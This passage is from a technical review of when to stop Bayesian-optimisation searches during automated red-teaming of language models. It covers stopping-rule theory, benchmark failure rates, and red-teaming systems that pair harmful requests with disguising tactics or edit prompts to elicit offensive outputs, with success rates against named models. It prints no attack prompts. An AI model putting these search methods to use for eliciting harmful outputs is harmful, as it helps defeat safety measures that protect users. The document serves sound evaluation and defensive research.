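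The proof only works if the search uses GP-UCB with the β in the formula. A search that picks tests by expected improvement or Thompson sampling may choose a prompt whose upper limit is not the highest, and then U(xₜ) no longer limits the worst score in the pool. Wang and colleagues' general principle applies to any search method with a computable regret bound that shrinks to zero.

### When the expected maximum stops changing

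Ishibashi, Karasuyama and colleagues (2023), in *A stopping criterion for Bayesian optimization*, objected that nobody had proved that the gap between the limits would ever close, so a search using the gap rule might never stop. They instead measure progress from one test to the next. Let Mₜ be the maximum score in the space, averaged over all the score functions that the surrogate considers possible after t tests. They call the distance between Mₜ and the true maximum the expected minimum simple regret ("minimum" because they write the problem as minimisation). The true maximum is unknown but fixed, so the change in this regret is just the change in Mₜ, and the surrogate can put a limit on that change.

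With probability at least 1 − δ, the change is no larger than the sum of three terms:

- the amount by which the new record prompt is expected to beat the old one, which is zero if the record has not changed
- the change in the predicted score of the record
- Gₜ₋₁ × √(KL/2), where Gₜ₋₁ is the gap between the upper and lower limits before the latest test.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the test changed the surrogate's predictions. For a test with predicted mean μ, standard deviation σ, noise variance τ² and observed score y, it is

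KL = ½ [ln(1 + σ²/τ²) − σ²/(σ² + τ²) + σ²(y − μ)²/(σ² + τ²)²].

The last part contains the squared surprise, so an unexpected score keeps the search going. The search stops when the sum falls below a threshold. Ishibashi and colleagues offer two ways to set the threshold. The first is to calculate how much random noise alone could change the result. The second is to take the median of the sum over roughly the first 20 tests and multiply it by a small fraction, such as 0.01.

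Ishibashi and colleagues prove that the sum shrinks to zero provided that the search uses the minimisation version of GP-UCB, that the record eventually stops changing, that the gap stays below some constant and that the surrogate's settings stay fixed. The search will therefore end under these conditions, but the proof does not show that the regret will be small when it does. They acknowledge that their rule can stop an inefficient search while the regret is still large.

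That could happen in red-teaming. Suppose the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap is 1 (the whole scale), and every test returns exactly the predicted score. A test of an unfamiliar prompt with σ = 0.15 gives a sum of about 0.59. Suppose the search then gets stuck and spends 100 tests on near-copies of one prompt. The surrogate's uncertainty about the next near-copy falls to 0.005, and the sum is 0.0035. If the sum was around 0.59 in the early tests, the median-based threshold is 0.0059, so the search stops even though the gap is still 1, because the 100 tests revealed nothing about the rest of the pool.

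The rule is therefore better at detecting that a search has stalled than at showing that no worse failure exists. Ishibashi and colleagues suggest using it as a signal to restart from a different point. A red team could likewise move to a different part of the pool or switch search methods when the sum becomes small.

### Simulating the whole pool

The gap rule and the GP-UCB bound add up the chances of error for each prompt as if no two errors could happen together. This is safe but can be far too cautious when many prompts are nearly the same. Wilson avoids the excess caution by simulating the whole pool's scores many times, including the correlations between prompts. If the scores have no noise, a simulated pool passes when its highest score exceeds the record by no more than ε. The search stops when the share of pools that pass is reliably high enough.

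The share is an estimate, so Wilson splits the allowed error δ into two parts. With δ = 0.05, he allows 2.5 percent for the chance that a worse prompt exists according to the surrogate, and 2.5 percent for error from simulating too few pools. The share must be at least 97.5 percent. If 64 simulated pools all pass, a confidence interval for the true share starts at 93 percent, which is too low. If 200 all pass, it starts at 97.8 percent. Wilson's algorithm begins with 64 simulations and adds more until the interval lies entirely above or below 97.5 percent. The number of simulations grows by half between checks, and the algorithm must also allow for checking the interval repeatedly. With Wilson's settings, it therefore needs at least 486 simulations to stop the search, even if every simulated pool passes.

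These allowances cover only the simulation error. The surrogate's own probability needs no t² factor, because a correct model's probabilities, given the scores so far, are correct in whichever round the search stops. For the same reason, a team that fully trusted its model could drop the factor from the gap rule.

Wilson proves that a search using this rule almost surely stops, and that the result is then within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ "under the model". Wang and colleagues still list the rule among the heuristics without theoretical guarantees, because it depends on numerical sampling and optimisation. Their objection is partly justified in a continuous space, where Wilson uses approximate draws and has to search for the peak of each one. Both steps introduce errors, and he leaves the size of those errors to future work. In a pool of 10,000 prompts, a computer can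 draw the scores exactly and check every one, so only the counting error remains, and his confidence intervals cover it. Exact draws would be impractical for a pool of a million prompts, like the largest Lee and colleagues searched, because the covariance matrix would have a trillion entries.

### How assumed correlation decides the outcome

In the running example, each untested prompt has a 0.38 percent chance of scoring above 0.70, so we would expect about 36 of the 9,500 to do so.

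If the surrogate models all the untested prompts as near-copies, they share one deviation from the mean, and the chance that any of them exceeds 0.70 is 0.4 percent. More than 99 percent of the simulated pools pass, so Wilson's rule stops the search. If the surrogate models the prompts as independent, almost every simulated pool contains some above 0.70, so the search continues.

Real pools lie between these extremes. One can picture the untested prompts as equal-sized groups, with perfect correlation within each group and none between groups:

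| Independent groups | Expected number of prompts above 0.70 | Chance that any prompt exceeds 0.70 | Wilson's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.4% | Stop |
| 6 | 36 | 2.3% | Stop |
| 7 | 36 | 2.7% | Continue |
| 100 | 36 | 32% | Continue |
| 9,500 | 36 | Nearly 100% | Continue |

The rule stops only if the 9,500 prompts amount to six or fewer independent groups. A pool with that little variety would hardly be worth building, so for most realistic pools the search in this example should continue. The gap rule continues the search in every row because its gap of 0.76 does not depend on the correlations between untested prompts, but continuing is unnecessary in the first two rows.

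Each prompt's mean and standard deviation are the same in all five rows. Only the correlations differ, and those come from the kernel. If the length scale is too long, unrelated prompts look like near-copies, and the search stops too early while appearing to have a 95 percent guarantee. Wilson recommends starting from assumptions that favour shorter length scales and larger variances, which make the search more likely to test too much instead.

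The team can also check the assumed correlations with only ten tests, on untested prompts chosen at random. If the untested prompts all shared one deviation, the ten scores would be nearly identical, and the team could judge the whole pool from the first. If the scores differ by much more than the judge's noise, the assumption is wrong and the team should not rely on it to stop. Ten similar scores are weaker evidence for the assumption, because the sample could easily miss a small group of unusual prompts.

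### What the guarantees assume

The proofs share most of their assumptions, although no two use exactly the same set. A fixed prompt pool makes some of them unnecessary:

| Assumption | What it does in the proofs | In a fixed prompt pool |
|---|---|---|
| The search space is compact (closed and bounded) | Allows a finite grid to cover the space | Always true |
| The score function is a random draw from the stated Gaussian process | Makes the predicted means, uncertainties and correlations correct | Needs checking |
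| The function is Lipschitz continuous with high probability | Rules out sharp spikes between grid points | Not needed |
| The noise is independent and Gaussian | Lets errors average out over repeated and nearby tests | Needs checking |

Wang and colleagues state all four. Wilson assumes that the kernel, rather than the function, is Lipschitz continuous, and that the search would eventually come arbitrarily close to every point in the space. He needs both conditions to prove that the search ends. The probability he calculates when it does end depends on the Gaussian process being right.

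The Lipschitz assumption restricts which kernels can be used in a continuous space. According to Srinivas and colleagues, it holds for the squared exponential kernel and the smoother Matérn kernels. It fails for the roughest common Matérn kernel, whose functions are continuous but have no slope almost anywhere. They conjecture that their result for continuous spaces does not hold for that kernel.

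The proofs' most demanding assumption is that the Gaussian process's mean, kernel, length scale and variance are known. In a real campaign, the team usually estimates them from the same scores it uses to decide when to stop. A bounded RKHS norm is an alternative assumption, but not a weaker version of this one. Srinivas and colleagues note that a random draw from a Gaussian process almost surely has an infinite RKHS norm, because draws are rougher than the functions in the RKHS. A team that wants to use the RKHS guarantee also has to supply an upper bound on the norm of a function it has barely observed.

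The RKHS result of Srinivas and colleagues relaxes the noise assumption, requiring only that the noise is bounded and averages zero given everything that happened before, but it needs the much larger β. A judge that consistently underrates a certain kind of harmful response violates even this weaker assumption. Its errors do not average out, and running the same prompts again would only make the surrogate more confident in the wrong scores.

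## How often the rules stop too early when the model is learned from data

Regret-based rules become much less reliable when the team has to estimate the surrogate's parameters from its own scores. In one benchmark with six input dimensions, this change alone cut the success rates of two leading rules from nearly 100 percent to about 20 percent. A common cause is an estimated length scale that is too long, which makes the surrogate's uncertainty too low in regions the search has barely tested.

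### Known and learned parameters compared

Wang and colleagues drew random functions from a Gaussian process and searched them with the surrogate's parameters either fixed at the values that generated the function or re-estimated as scores came in. Each search started from five spread-out points, and GP-UCB chose the rest, up to a budget of 512 tests in six dimensions. They ran each setting with 50 random seeds. They set ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, so a rule that met its guarantee would end within 0.1 of the optimum in at least 95 percent of runs.

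They compared five rules: Wilson's (ε, δ) rule, which simulates the regret; the gap rule from *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*; their own tightened GP-UCB bound; Ishibashi and colleagues' rule, which tracks changes in the expected maximum; and a relative of the expected-improvement rule, which stops when the expected gain from one more test is negligible. These are the six-dimensional results at the lower of two noise levels:

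| Rule | Success, known parameters | Mean tests | Success, learned parameters | Mean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ε, δ) rule | 96% | 14 | 20% | 8 |
| Gap rule | 100% | 40 | 18% | 10 |
| Tightened GP-UCB bound | 100% | 483 | 72% | 124 |
| Change in expected maximum | 34% | 7 | 12% | 7 |
| Expected gain from one test | 66% | 330 | 64% | 301 |
| No rule, full budget | 100% | 512 | 100% | 512 |

With learned parameters, the search needed an average of 17 tests to find a good enough point, up from 10. The (ε, δ) rule nevertheless stopped it sooner, after 8 tests instead of 14. Five of those eight were probably the starting points, since no rule averaged fewer than 6 tests on any problem. That would mean the rule typically ended the search after the surrogate had chosen about three tests.

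The tightened bound did best of the five. With known parameters none of its 50 runs failed, but this is partly because its stopping condition held in only 12 of them, and the other 38 used the whole budget. With learned parameters it stopped much earlier, and 28 percent of runs failed, rising to 40 percent at the higher noise level.

The average for the expected-gain rule is also misleading. All the rules were used with the same kind of GP-UCB search, in which the best score can only improve over time, yet this rule had a larger average regret after 330 tests than the (ε, δ) rule had after 14. This is probably because about a third of the runs stopped almost at once and the rest never stopped.

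In two dimensions, success rates fell much less, from 98 to 88 percent for the (ε, δ) rule and from 100 to 94 percent for the tightened bound. Wang and colleagues also went beyond random functions, using the same kernel with learned parameters on ten problems that included standard test functions and two real machine-learning tuning tasks. Rosenbrock, a standard test function, was the only problem on which any rule both stopped early and met the 95 percent target. On the two tuning tasks, the tightened bound succeeded in 78 and 76 percent of runs and the (ε, δ) rule in 62 and 60 percent.

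### Why Wilson's results were better

Wilson's rule did much better on his own benchmark. On random functions in four dimensions, learning the parameters reduced its success rate from 99 to 88 percent at the lower noise level and from 96 to 92 percent at the higher one. The median stopping times with learned parameters were 61 and 100 tests. He used 100 runs per setting, so chance can't explain the difference between 88 percent and 20 percent.

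The gap rule did worse in Wilson's tests. At the lower noise level, its success rate fell from 97 to 66 percent, even though he had tuned its cutoff in hindsight on the runs with known parameters. Without that tuning, it fell from 66 to 30 percent.

The number of dimensions cannot fully explain why the two benchmarks' results differ. Wilson did not test learned parameters on random functions in six dimensions, but both benchmarks include Hartmann-3, a standard function with three inputs, with the same tolerance of 0.1. On that function, the (ε, δ) rule succeeded in all of Wilson's runs and in 54 percent of those by Wang and colleagues. Wilson's searches chose tests using a close relative of expected improvement and found a good enough point after 14 tests on average. The GP-UCB searches needed 47, so a rule that stopped them after the same number of tests would have failed more often.

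The amount of data used to estimate the parameters probably matters most. In six dimensions with known parameters, the (ε, δ) rule stopped after an average of 141 tests in Wilson's benchmark but only 14 in the other. The second benchmark's random functions must have been easier, perhaps because they were smoother or varied over a smaller range. On an easy function, the rule can stop early, when the parameters have been estimated from very few scores. Wilson's four-dimensional surrogate had seven parameters to estimate: four length scales, a mean, a variance and a noise level. There were usually at least 60 scores to estimate them from when the search stopped, compared with about 8 in the six-dimensional runs that went wrong. Neither benchmark varies these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

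A red team could easily have too little data by this standard. If it gave each dimension of a 768-dimensional embedding its own length scale, the surrogate would have at least 768 parameters to fit from the 500 scores in the running example.

### Benchmarks that charge for each test

A search that stops after 10 tests and one that stops after 500 count equally towards a rule's success rate if both find the optimum. Xie and colleagues instead scored rules by regret plus the cost of testing. On that measure, their cost-based rule usually matched or beat the alternatives when paired with the acquisition functions it was designed for. If tests are expensive enough, a rule can do well on this measure and still often miss the worst failure.

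Expected improvement can also stop a search too early when tests cost little, because it looks only one test ahead. *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2026) compared it with a rule that looks further ahead, on tuning tasks where training runs can be paused and resumed. Expected improvement was no worse in seven of nine comparisons at the three highest test costs, but in only three of twelve at the four lower costs, including none at the lowest. An automated red-teaming test usually costs little compared with the value of finding a serious failure, so a red team will often be in the range where expected improvement works worst.

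### How a long length scale ends a search

Re-estimating the kernel lets the scores themselves change the surrogate's uncertainty. If the first few scores vary little, or vary gradually, the best-fitting length scale is long. Each test then lowers the surrogate's uncertainty everywhere, even at distant points, and the stopping condition is met.

The running example shows how small an error in the length scale can make the search stop too early. Suppose every untested prompt is two length scales from a tested prompt that scored 0.30. The standard deviation for the untested prompts is then 0.149. With the narrow ranges that both benchmarks used for the gap rule, 3.0 standard deviations at test 500, the gap is 0.15, which is above the tolerance of 0.1, so the search should continue. If the team overestimates the length scale by 70 percent, the standard deviation drops to 0.130 and the gap to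 0.09, so the search stops even though nobody has run another test. With the full ranges of 7.1 standard deviations, the team would have to overestimate the length scale about fivefold for the search to stop too early.

Wilson found a clear real case in Hartmann-6, a standard test function with six inputs. In 33 percent of runs, the surrogate overestimated the function's smoothness and the search settled in a local minimum of −3.20 instead of the true minimum of −3.32. The (ε, δ) rule stopped after a median of 40 tests and succeeded in 64 percent of runs. Stopping later would hardly have helped, because only 67 percent of the searches had found the true minimum even after 256 tests. Wilson notes that nearly all the runs would have counted as successes with a slightly larger tolerance, but the surrogate's predictions could not have shown that the miss was so small. He also saw runs stop too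 early because the surrogate had underestimated the variance, which narrows the ranges in the same way.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, explain why more data may fail to correct the error. Their example is a function that is almost a straight line except for one bump, which contains the maximum. Common kernels assume that a function varies at about the same rate everywhere, so scores from the straight part lead to a long length-scale estimate for the whole space, and the surrogate's ranges no longer contain the bump. GP-UCB then keeps testing around a lower peak elsewhere and never collects the scores needed to correct the estimate. This happened even though the initial assumptions favoured short length scales. A target model that refuses almost everything except one narrow family of prompts would give a score function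 of this shape.

### A search that never finds the optimum

Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, proved that expected improvement can permanently miss the optimum when the kernel's parameters are estimated from noise-free data. If the parameters are fixed in advance, the search converges on the optimum of every function in the kernel's RKHS. If the software estimates them by maximum likelihood, as is standard, there are functions in the same space on which the search almost certainly never gets within some fixed distance of the optimum. The result covers the Matérn kernels, and Marco Locatelli had proved a similar one for a rougher model in 1997.

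The failure comes from the variance estimate. Once the length scale is fixed, the maximum likelihood estimate is

v = S / n,

where n is the number of tests and S adds up the squared surprises, each measured relative to the surrogate's uncertainty before that test. For any function in the RKHS, S can never exceed a fixed limit. As n grows, v therefore shrinks towards zero, whether or not the search has explored the whole space.

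Suppose a team estimates a standard deviation of 0.15 after 100 tests, and the next 400 scores match the surrogate's predictions exactly. S stays the same while n rises fivefold, so the standard deviation for a prompt far from any test falls to 0.067. If that prompt's predicted mean is still 0.30 and the record is 0.60, its expected improvement falls from 0.0013 to about 0.00000005, even if none of the 400 new tests were near it.

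Bull restored convergence by leaving out the division by n, so that the variance estimate can't shrink. He also showed that choosing a small share of tests at random gives near-optimal convergence rates. Neither change lets a team confirm that it has finished. He notes that a function can look simple in all the data so far and still have a spike that nobody has observed.

His theorem applies to continuous spaces. In a fixed prompt pool without noise, a search that never repeats a prompt will eventually test the worst one, but it may have to test most of the pool first.

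### Remedies

Demanding a stricter guarantee does little to improve the results. Wang and colleagues varied both tolerances for their own rule on the six-dimensional functions at the lower noise level. Tightening ε from 0.2 to 0.05 raised the average stopping time from 52 tests to 149, yet the average regret stayed at 0.051. Raising the required confidence from 80 to 99 percent raised the success rate only from 74 to 78 percent. Both settings rely on the surrogate's uncertainty estimates, which were wrong.

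Wilson recommends starting from shorter length scales, which addresses the cause more directly, but his own benchmark started from longer ones. According to his appendix, the initial assumption for each length scale has a median of about 1.65 in a space one unit wide, while he drew the four-dimensional functions with a length scale of 0.5. He chose broad assumptions on purpose, so his rule might do better than 88 percent with more careful ones.

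Berkenkamp and colleagues shorten the length scale as the search goes on. In one version, the software takes the current estimate ℓ̂ and uses

ℓₜ = ℓ̂ / max(g(t), 1),

where g(t) is a slowly growing function such as ln t. At test 500, ln t is 6.2, enough to undo a sixfold overestimate. They also gradually raise the assumed limit on the function's RKHS norm. They prove that GP-UCB with these changes eventually converges on the optimum, even if the first guess was badly wrong.

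The proof divides the search into an early phase, when the surrogate's ranges may be wrong, and a later one, when they are reliable. The changeover depends on the true length scale, which a team doesn't know, so it can't tell which phase the search is in or use the theorem to decide when to stop. Shorter length scales also require more testing. With the squared exponential kernel, halving the length scale doubles the bound on the maximum information gain once for each dimension, which makes it 64 times larger in six dimensions.

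Another option, which Wilson suggests to avoid overconfidence, is to average over many plausible parameter values instead of using the single best estimate. This helps when the data leave short length scales plausible. In the example with the bump, the data had made short length scales look very unlikely, and Berkenkamp and colleagues found that the averaged ranges still missed the true function.

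He, Koppel and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Stopping Bayesian Optimization under Uncertain Surrogate Model Means*, address a different error, in the model's mean function. According to Wang and colleagues, they extend the (ε, δ) rule by drawing the mean function's parameters from their probable values in each simulation instead of fixing them. If the general level of the untested scores in the running example were 0.35 instead of 0.30, the expected number of prompts above 0.70 would rise from 36 to about 93. But sampling the mean does not correct a length scale that is too long.

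Wilson also recommends a large fixed budget as a backstop. This ensures that a search eventually stops, but it doesn't prevent one from stopping too early. Preventing that takes a minimum number of tests, like the 20 that Xie and colleagues require. In Wilson's four-dimensional runs with learned parameters, the smallest fixed budgets that would have given 95 percent success were 79 tests at the lower noise level and 157 at the higher one. His rule stopped at medians of 61 and 100. Wilson could calculate the fixed budgets only because he knew the true optimum.

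Wang and colleagues report that their rule handled one kind of modelling error well, a wrong smoothness setting in the Matérn kernel. This setting is separate from the length scale and controls how jagged the function is over short distances. They drew functions with a setting of 1.25 and gave the surrogate a setting of 1.5 or 2.5, which corresponds to smoother functions. The rule stopped within 0.1 of the optimum in all 200 runs and saved 22 to 56 percent of the tests. The surrogate was given the true length scale, variance and noise level in half of the runs and learned them in the other half.

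However, all 200 runs were in two dimensions, where learned parameters had also done little harm in the main benchmark. The (ε, δ) rule, whose success rate fell to 20 percent in six dimensions, succeeded in 94 to 96 percent of runs here after only six or seven tests on average. The experiment is therefore too easy to show how well the tightened bound would work with the wrong smoothness setting in six dimensions or more.

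## Bayesian optimisation in red-teaming, and how searches end in practice

Red-teaming systems use surrogates to choose tests, but rarely to decide when to stop. Four systems from 2023 to 2026 ended their main searches after a fixed number of tests, and two of them were still finding failures at a steady rate near the end. When new failures do become rare, the search itself may be the cause, because a search that learns from its successes tends to produce increasingly similar tests.

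### Bayesian red teaming

Lee and colleagues introduced Bayesian red teaming in 2023 to find many different failures with a limited number of queries. In their main experiment, they tested BlenderBot-3B, an open-source chatbot, using a pool of a million questions written by another language model. A classifier rated each exchange for offensiveness from −1 to 1, and any score above 0 counted as a failure.

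Their surrogate has a separate length scale for each of the 768 dimensions of the sentence embeddings. To limit computation, the software fits these length scales to the scores of at most 1,000 tested prompts, chosen to be as different from each other as possible. That is little more than one score per length scale, which can be enough to rank prompts better than chance but is a weak basis for a stopping rule.

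The search chooses tests by expected improvement, but in an adjusted score:

f(x) − w · s(x)

Here s(x) measures how much wording the known failures would share if x joined them, and w is the weight on that penalty. The software can calculate s(x) exactly from the text, so the surrogate only has to predict f(x). The software raises w when the failures become too similar and lowers it when they are varied enough. It also treats every known failure as if it had scored 0, the failure threshold, so that milder failures are still useful to the search after it finds an extreme one.

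The software tests prompts in batches of ten. To fill a batch, it shortlists the 200 prompts with the highest expected improvement and takes the best one. It then adds prompts one at a time, choosing each to maximise the surrogate's joint uncertainty about the batch. This avoids testing ten versions of the same question.

A second version also edits the prompts by replacing words, which extends the search to every text within a few replacements of the pool. It uses two Gaussian processes. One predicts the highest score that editing a given question could reach, and the other predicts the scores of the edited versions. These are the results after 20,000 tests:

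| Method | Tests that failed | Failures found | Shared wording (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the pool | 0.8% | 160 | 51.6 |
| Bayesian search of the pool | 10.3% | 2,060 | 50.8 |
| Best baseline that writes new prompts | 12.0% | 2,400 | 58.9 |
| Bayesian search with editing | 39.1% | 7,820 | 48.6 |

The editing version found more than three times as many failures as the best baseline, and more varied ones, even though the baseline had the advantage of learning from the target's responses to all million questions in the pool. Lee and colleagues then removed every question that looked offensive on its own, leaving only failures that a simple input filter would miss. A version of the editing search that also used the filter's scores still made the target fail in 15.6 percent of tests, compared with 5.4 percent for the best baseline.

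The algorithm stops when it has spent its query budget, without checking whether any failures remain. The random baseline gives a rough estimate of how many were left. If 0.8 percent of randomly chosen questions cause a failure, the pool contains about 8,000 such questions. The pool-only search found 2,060 of them, so about three-quarters remained untested. On a smaller pool of 63,000 messages from deliberately provocative conversations, the same calculation gives about 16,000 failures, of which the search found 63 percent. Any team can make this estimate by setting aside part of its budget for random tests, and the estimate doesn't depend on the surrogate being accurate.

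### Learning from other models' failures

Huang and colleagues' ProEval framework (April 2026) compensates for the shortage of data by first training the surrogate on other models' results. This works only if those models tend to fail on the same prompts as the target. In estimates of a model's average failure rate, a badly matched source model could make the error up to 100 times larger. The software therefore groups models by their past results, uses only those in the target's group, and gives no estimate if the group has fewer than three members.

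ProEval has three versions for finding individual failures. The first searches a fixed pool and, among the prompts that might make the model fail, chooses the one whose outcome is most uncertain. The second gives the most promising prompts to a language model as examples and asks it to write a harder one. The third also assigns each new prompt a topic, chosen with a bandit algorithm, which divides tests among options whose success rates are unknown.

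Huang and colleagues tested these versions on mathematics and general reasoning questions, where a failure is a wrong answer, so the results may not carry over to harmful requests. The target was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each of the ten runs had 100 tests. In the mathematics pool, 30 percent of the chosen questions caused a failure, compared with 7 percent of random ones. When the mathematics questions were newly written, the failure rate was 31 percent for those from the topic-based version and 7 percent for those from an unguided language model. On reasoning questions, the rate was 26 percent for the topic-based version, 30 percent for the unguided model and 40 percent for the version without assigned topics.

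The pool search found more failures partly by staying in similar areas. Its failures scored about 0.7 on a measure of spread in embedding space for both kinds of question, compared with 1.0 for random choice. Writing new prompts brought the score back to between 0.94 and 1.0.

Every run ended at 100 tests. In the versions that write new prompts, the failure count was still rising almost linearly at that point, so the searches were far from finding every failure.

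ProEval's pool search is limited to prompts whose μ + βσ reaches the failure threshold, so a team could in principle stop when no eligible prompt remains. Huang and colleagues don't use the rule this way, and the stopping point would depend heavily on β. In the running example, with β set to 0, no prompt is eligible and the search would stop at once, although the surrogate predicts about 870 failures among the 9,500 untested prompts. With β set to 2, all 9,500 are eligible.

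### Search spaces too large to score

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a search with too many options to score them all. The software pairs one of 50,500 harmful requests with one of 13,311 tactics for disguising it, and a language model writes the test from the pair. There are about 670 million pairs, and adding a second tactic raises the number of combinations above 8 trillion.

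The surrogate is a small neural network. In each trial, it scores 500 random pairs and one is picked by Thompson sampling, as CART does with risk categories. Over 10,000 trials, the network scores at most 5 million pairs, less than 1 percent of the total. The expected-improvement rule needs the largest expected improvement over all untested pairs, so the team could not apply it even if the network's predictions were perfect.

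One setting controls how strongly the search favours combinations like those that have already worked. Zymet and colleagues compared two values of it with random pairing. These are the results against Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta:

| Search | Successful tests out of 10,000 | Different requests among them | Average similarity of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairing | 876 | 864 | 0.146 |
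| Adaptive, more exploration | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.152 |
| Adaptive, less exploration | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.240 |

The less exploratory search produced five times as many successes as random pairing but covered only 22 percent more requests. The more exploratory search had about a third as many successes but covered more requests. The number of successes is therefore a poor measure of how much of the space a search has covered.

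### How the endings compare

The endings in use support different reports:

| Ending | What the team can report | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | The failures found for a known cost | How many failures are left |
| First success, or a target success rate | That the behaviour can occur | How many other prompts cause it |
| Plateau in findings | That this search has levelled off | Whether another search would find more |
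| Loss of diversity | That the tests have become too similar | Whether the target is safe |

A fixed budget makes it easy to compare methods, but a small budget can run out just before the search finds its first failure. Zhang and colleagues describe a CART run in which the first 12 tests, one for each risk category, found no failures, but the thirteenth found one. The search then used two-thirds of its remaining tests on the two weakest categories, and the highest risk score reached 4.37 out of 5.

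Zymet and colleagues used the second kind of ending when they compared their method with others on HarmBench, a public set of harmful behaviours. For each of 400 behaviours, the search stopped at the first success or after 150 attempts. It succeeded on every behaviour against Mistral-7B and on 93.4 percent against Llama-3-70B. Stopping at the first success is sensible if the question is whether a behaviour can occur, because one success proves that it can. The 26 or so failures against Llama-3-70B show only that 150 attempts did not produce those behaviours.

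A plateau in the cumulative failure rate is easy to misread as a sign that a search is running out of failures. Zhang and colleagues tracked this rate, the percentage of all tests so far that had failed, as a campaign grew to 285 tests. GPT-5.5 wrote the tests, Kimi K2.6 was the target, and seven different models took turns as the judge. Averaged over the seven judges, the rate was 57.73 percent after 225 tests and 57.83 percent after 285. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the measured rate had become stable, but about 35 of the last 60 tests failed, so the search was still finding failures as fast as before.

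A cumulative rate also flattens because each new test counts for less as the total grows. After 285 tests, another 15 can move the average by at most about 5 percentage points, whatever their results. A team checking whether a search is running out of new failures should instead plot the number of new kinds of failure in each recent batch.

Even a plateau in new kinds of failure depends on which model writes the tests. In the same set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues had each of the seven models in turn write tests for the same target, Kimi. Averaged over the judges, the failure rate ranged from 13 percent when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the tests to 58 percent when GPT-5.5 did. The choice of test writer explained 74 percent of the variation in failure rates, while the judge on its own explained only 6 percent. A team that used only Gemini could have seen its results level off at a low failure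 rate and concluded that Kimi was much safer than GPT-5.5's tests showed.

### Searches that narrow as they succeed

A single searcher's attacks can also become less varied during a campaign. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this in three runs that trained an attacker model and a target model against each other. Each of the 12 rounds updated the attacker twice, rewarding only successful attacks, and then trained the target to refuse attacks that had worked.

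After each update, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful behaviours. Tava calculated the average embedding distance between the prompts for the same behaviour, and compared it with the distance before training:

diversity retained = Σ d(b, now) / Σ d(b, start),

where d(b, ·) is the average distance for behaviour b and both sums run over the behaviours. A value of 1 means no change. Success was the percentage of behaviours on which the attacker's first prompt worked against the original, untrained target.

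| Run | Diversity retained at round 12 | Success before training | Success at round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0% | 77% |

The attackers' diversity fell by 37 to 39 percent as they became far more successful. In two runs it first rose, to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value, so an early check would have shown the opposite trend. Requests framed as fiction or as a hypothetical rose from 14 percent of successes in the first three updates to 63 percent in the last three.

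Part of the measured loss of diversity comes from prompt length, because longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings and the attackers' prompts grew longer. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the loss was 28 to 32 percent. The experiment has no comparison run with an unchanging target, so it can't show whether training the two models together caused the loss. Tava decided to end the runs after seeing that diversity had fallen below the study's threshold in all three. The budget was part of the reason, but stopping at that point makes the result look somewhat more certain than it is.

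Narrowing would still be expected, because an attacker that earns the same reward for its hundredth success with one approach as for its first with another has no incentive to look for new approaches. Zhang and colleagues try to counter this by requiring each test to differ from earlier ones in setting, role, language or format. The test writer receives short descriptions of the 12 most recent tests and the five with the highest risk scores. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an old pattern can return once it is no longer on that list.

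A plateau is weaker evidence when the searcher has narrowed. Suppose a varied searcher would trigger one kind of failure in 1 of every 100 tests. The chance of missing that failure in 300 tests is then about 5 percent, so 300 tests without it are good evidence that it is rarer than that. If the searcher has narrowed and would now trigger it only once in 1,000 tests, the chance of missing it in 300 tests is 74 percent. The target is equally vulnerable in both cases, and the team sees the same plateau.

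The success rate can mislead in the same way once developers start fixing what the search finds. By the end of Tava's first run, 79 percent of successes came from the fictional or hypothetical framing. If the developers trained the target to resist that framing, the attacker's success rate would probably fall sharply, even if other approaches still worked.

Tava's design includes a check for one version of this problem. The study set three conditions in advance for abandoning a run as broken. One applied if the attacker had at some point succeeded within eight attempts on at least half of the behaviours, but later did so on no more than 10 percent of them at four consecutive checkpoints. Because the study always measured success against the original target, such a drop could only have come from the attacker. No run met any of the three conditions. A red team can copy the idea by keeping an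 old version of its target and occasionally running the current search against it. If the search no longer finds failures that the old version is known to have, the search has deteriorated.

That check won't detect an attacker that still succeeds but in fewer ways, as happened in all three of Tava's runs. To detect this, a team needs a second searcher with a different history, which can be one already trained on another model. Zymet and colleagues took a search trained on Mistral-7B and ran it against Llama-3-70B without retraining. It succeeded in 25 percent of tests, compared with 9 percent for random pairing and 45 percent for a search trained on Llama-3-70B. If the borrowed searcher quickly finds new kinds of failure after the first search has levelled off, the first search levelled off because of its own limits and the campaign should continue. If it finds nothing new, the case for stopping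 is stronger, although two searchers that draw on the same list of requests and tactics will both miss whatever the list leaves out.

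## Finding the worst failure and finding all of them

Bayesian optimisation stopping rules measure progress towards finding the single worst failure. Red teams usually want to find the other failures too, even when they choose tests with an optimisation method, as Lee and colleagues do. A search can satisfy an optimisation rule while hundreds of failures remain untested, and finding a severe failure early makes this more likely.

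### What is left when the search stops

In the running example, the surrogate gives each of the 9,500 untested prompts a 9.1 percent chance of exceeding the failure threshold of 0.5, or about 867 expected failures. The expected-improvement rule with a threshold of 0.01 still stops the search, because it counts only scores above the record of 0.60, and about 650 of the 867 would score between 0.50 and 0.60.

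A higher record makes the rule easier to satisfy but leaves the number of failures unchanged:

| Record score | Expected improvement per prompt | Expected prompts above the record | Expected untested failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.0013 | 216 | 867 |
| 0.70 | 0.0002 | 36 | 867 |
| 0.80 | 0.00002 | 4 | 867 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 867 |

In the last row, the simple regret is zero because one failure has the maximum possible score of 1. This could happen on the first test of a campaign. The team would then have proof, without a surrogate, that no worse failure exists, but would know almost nothing about how many other failures there are.

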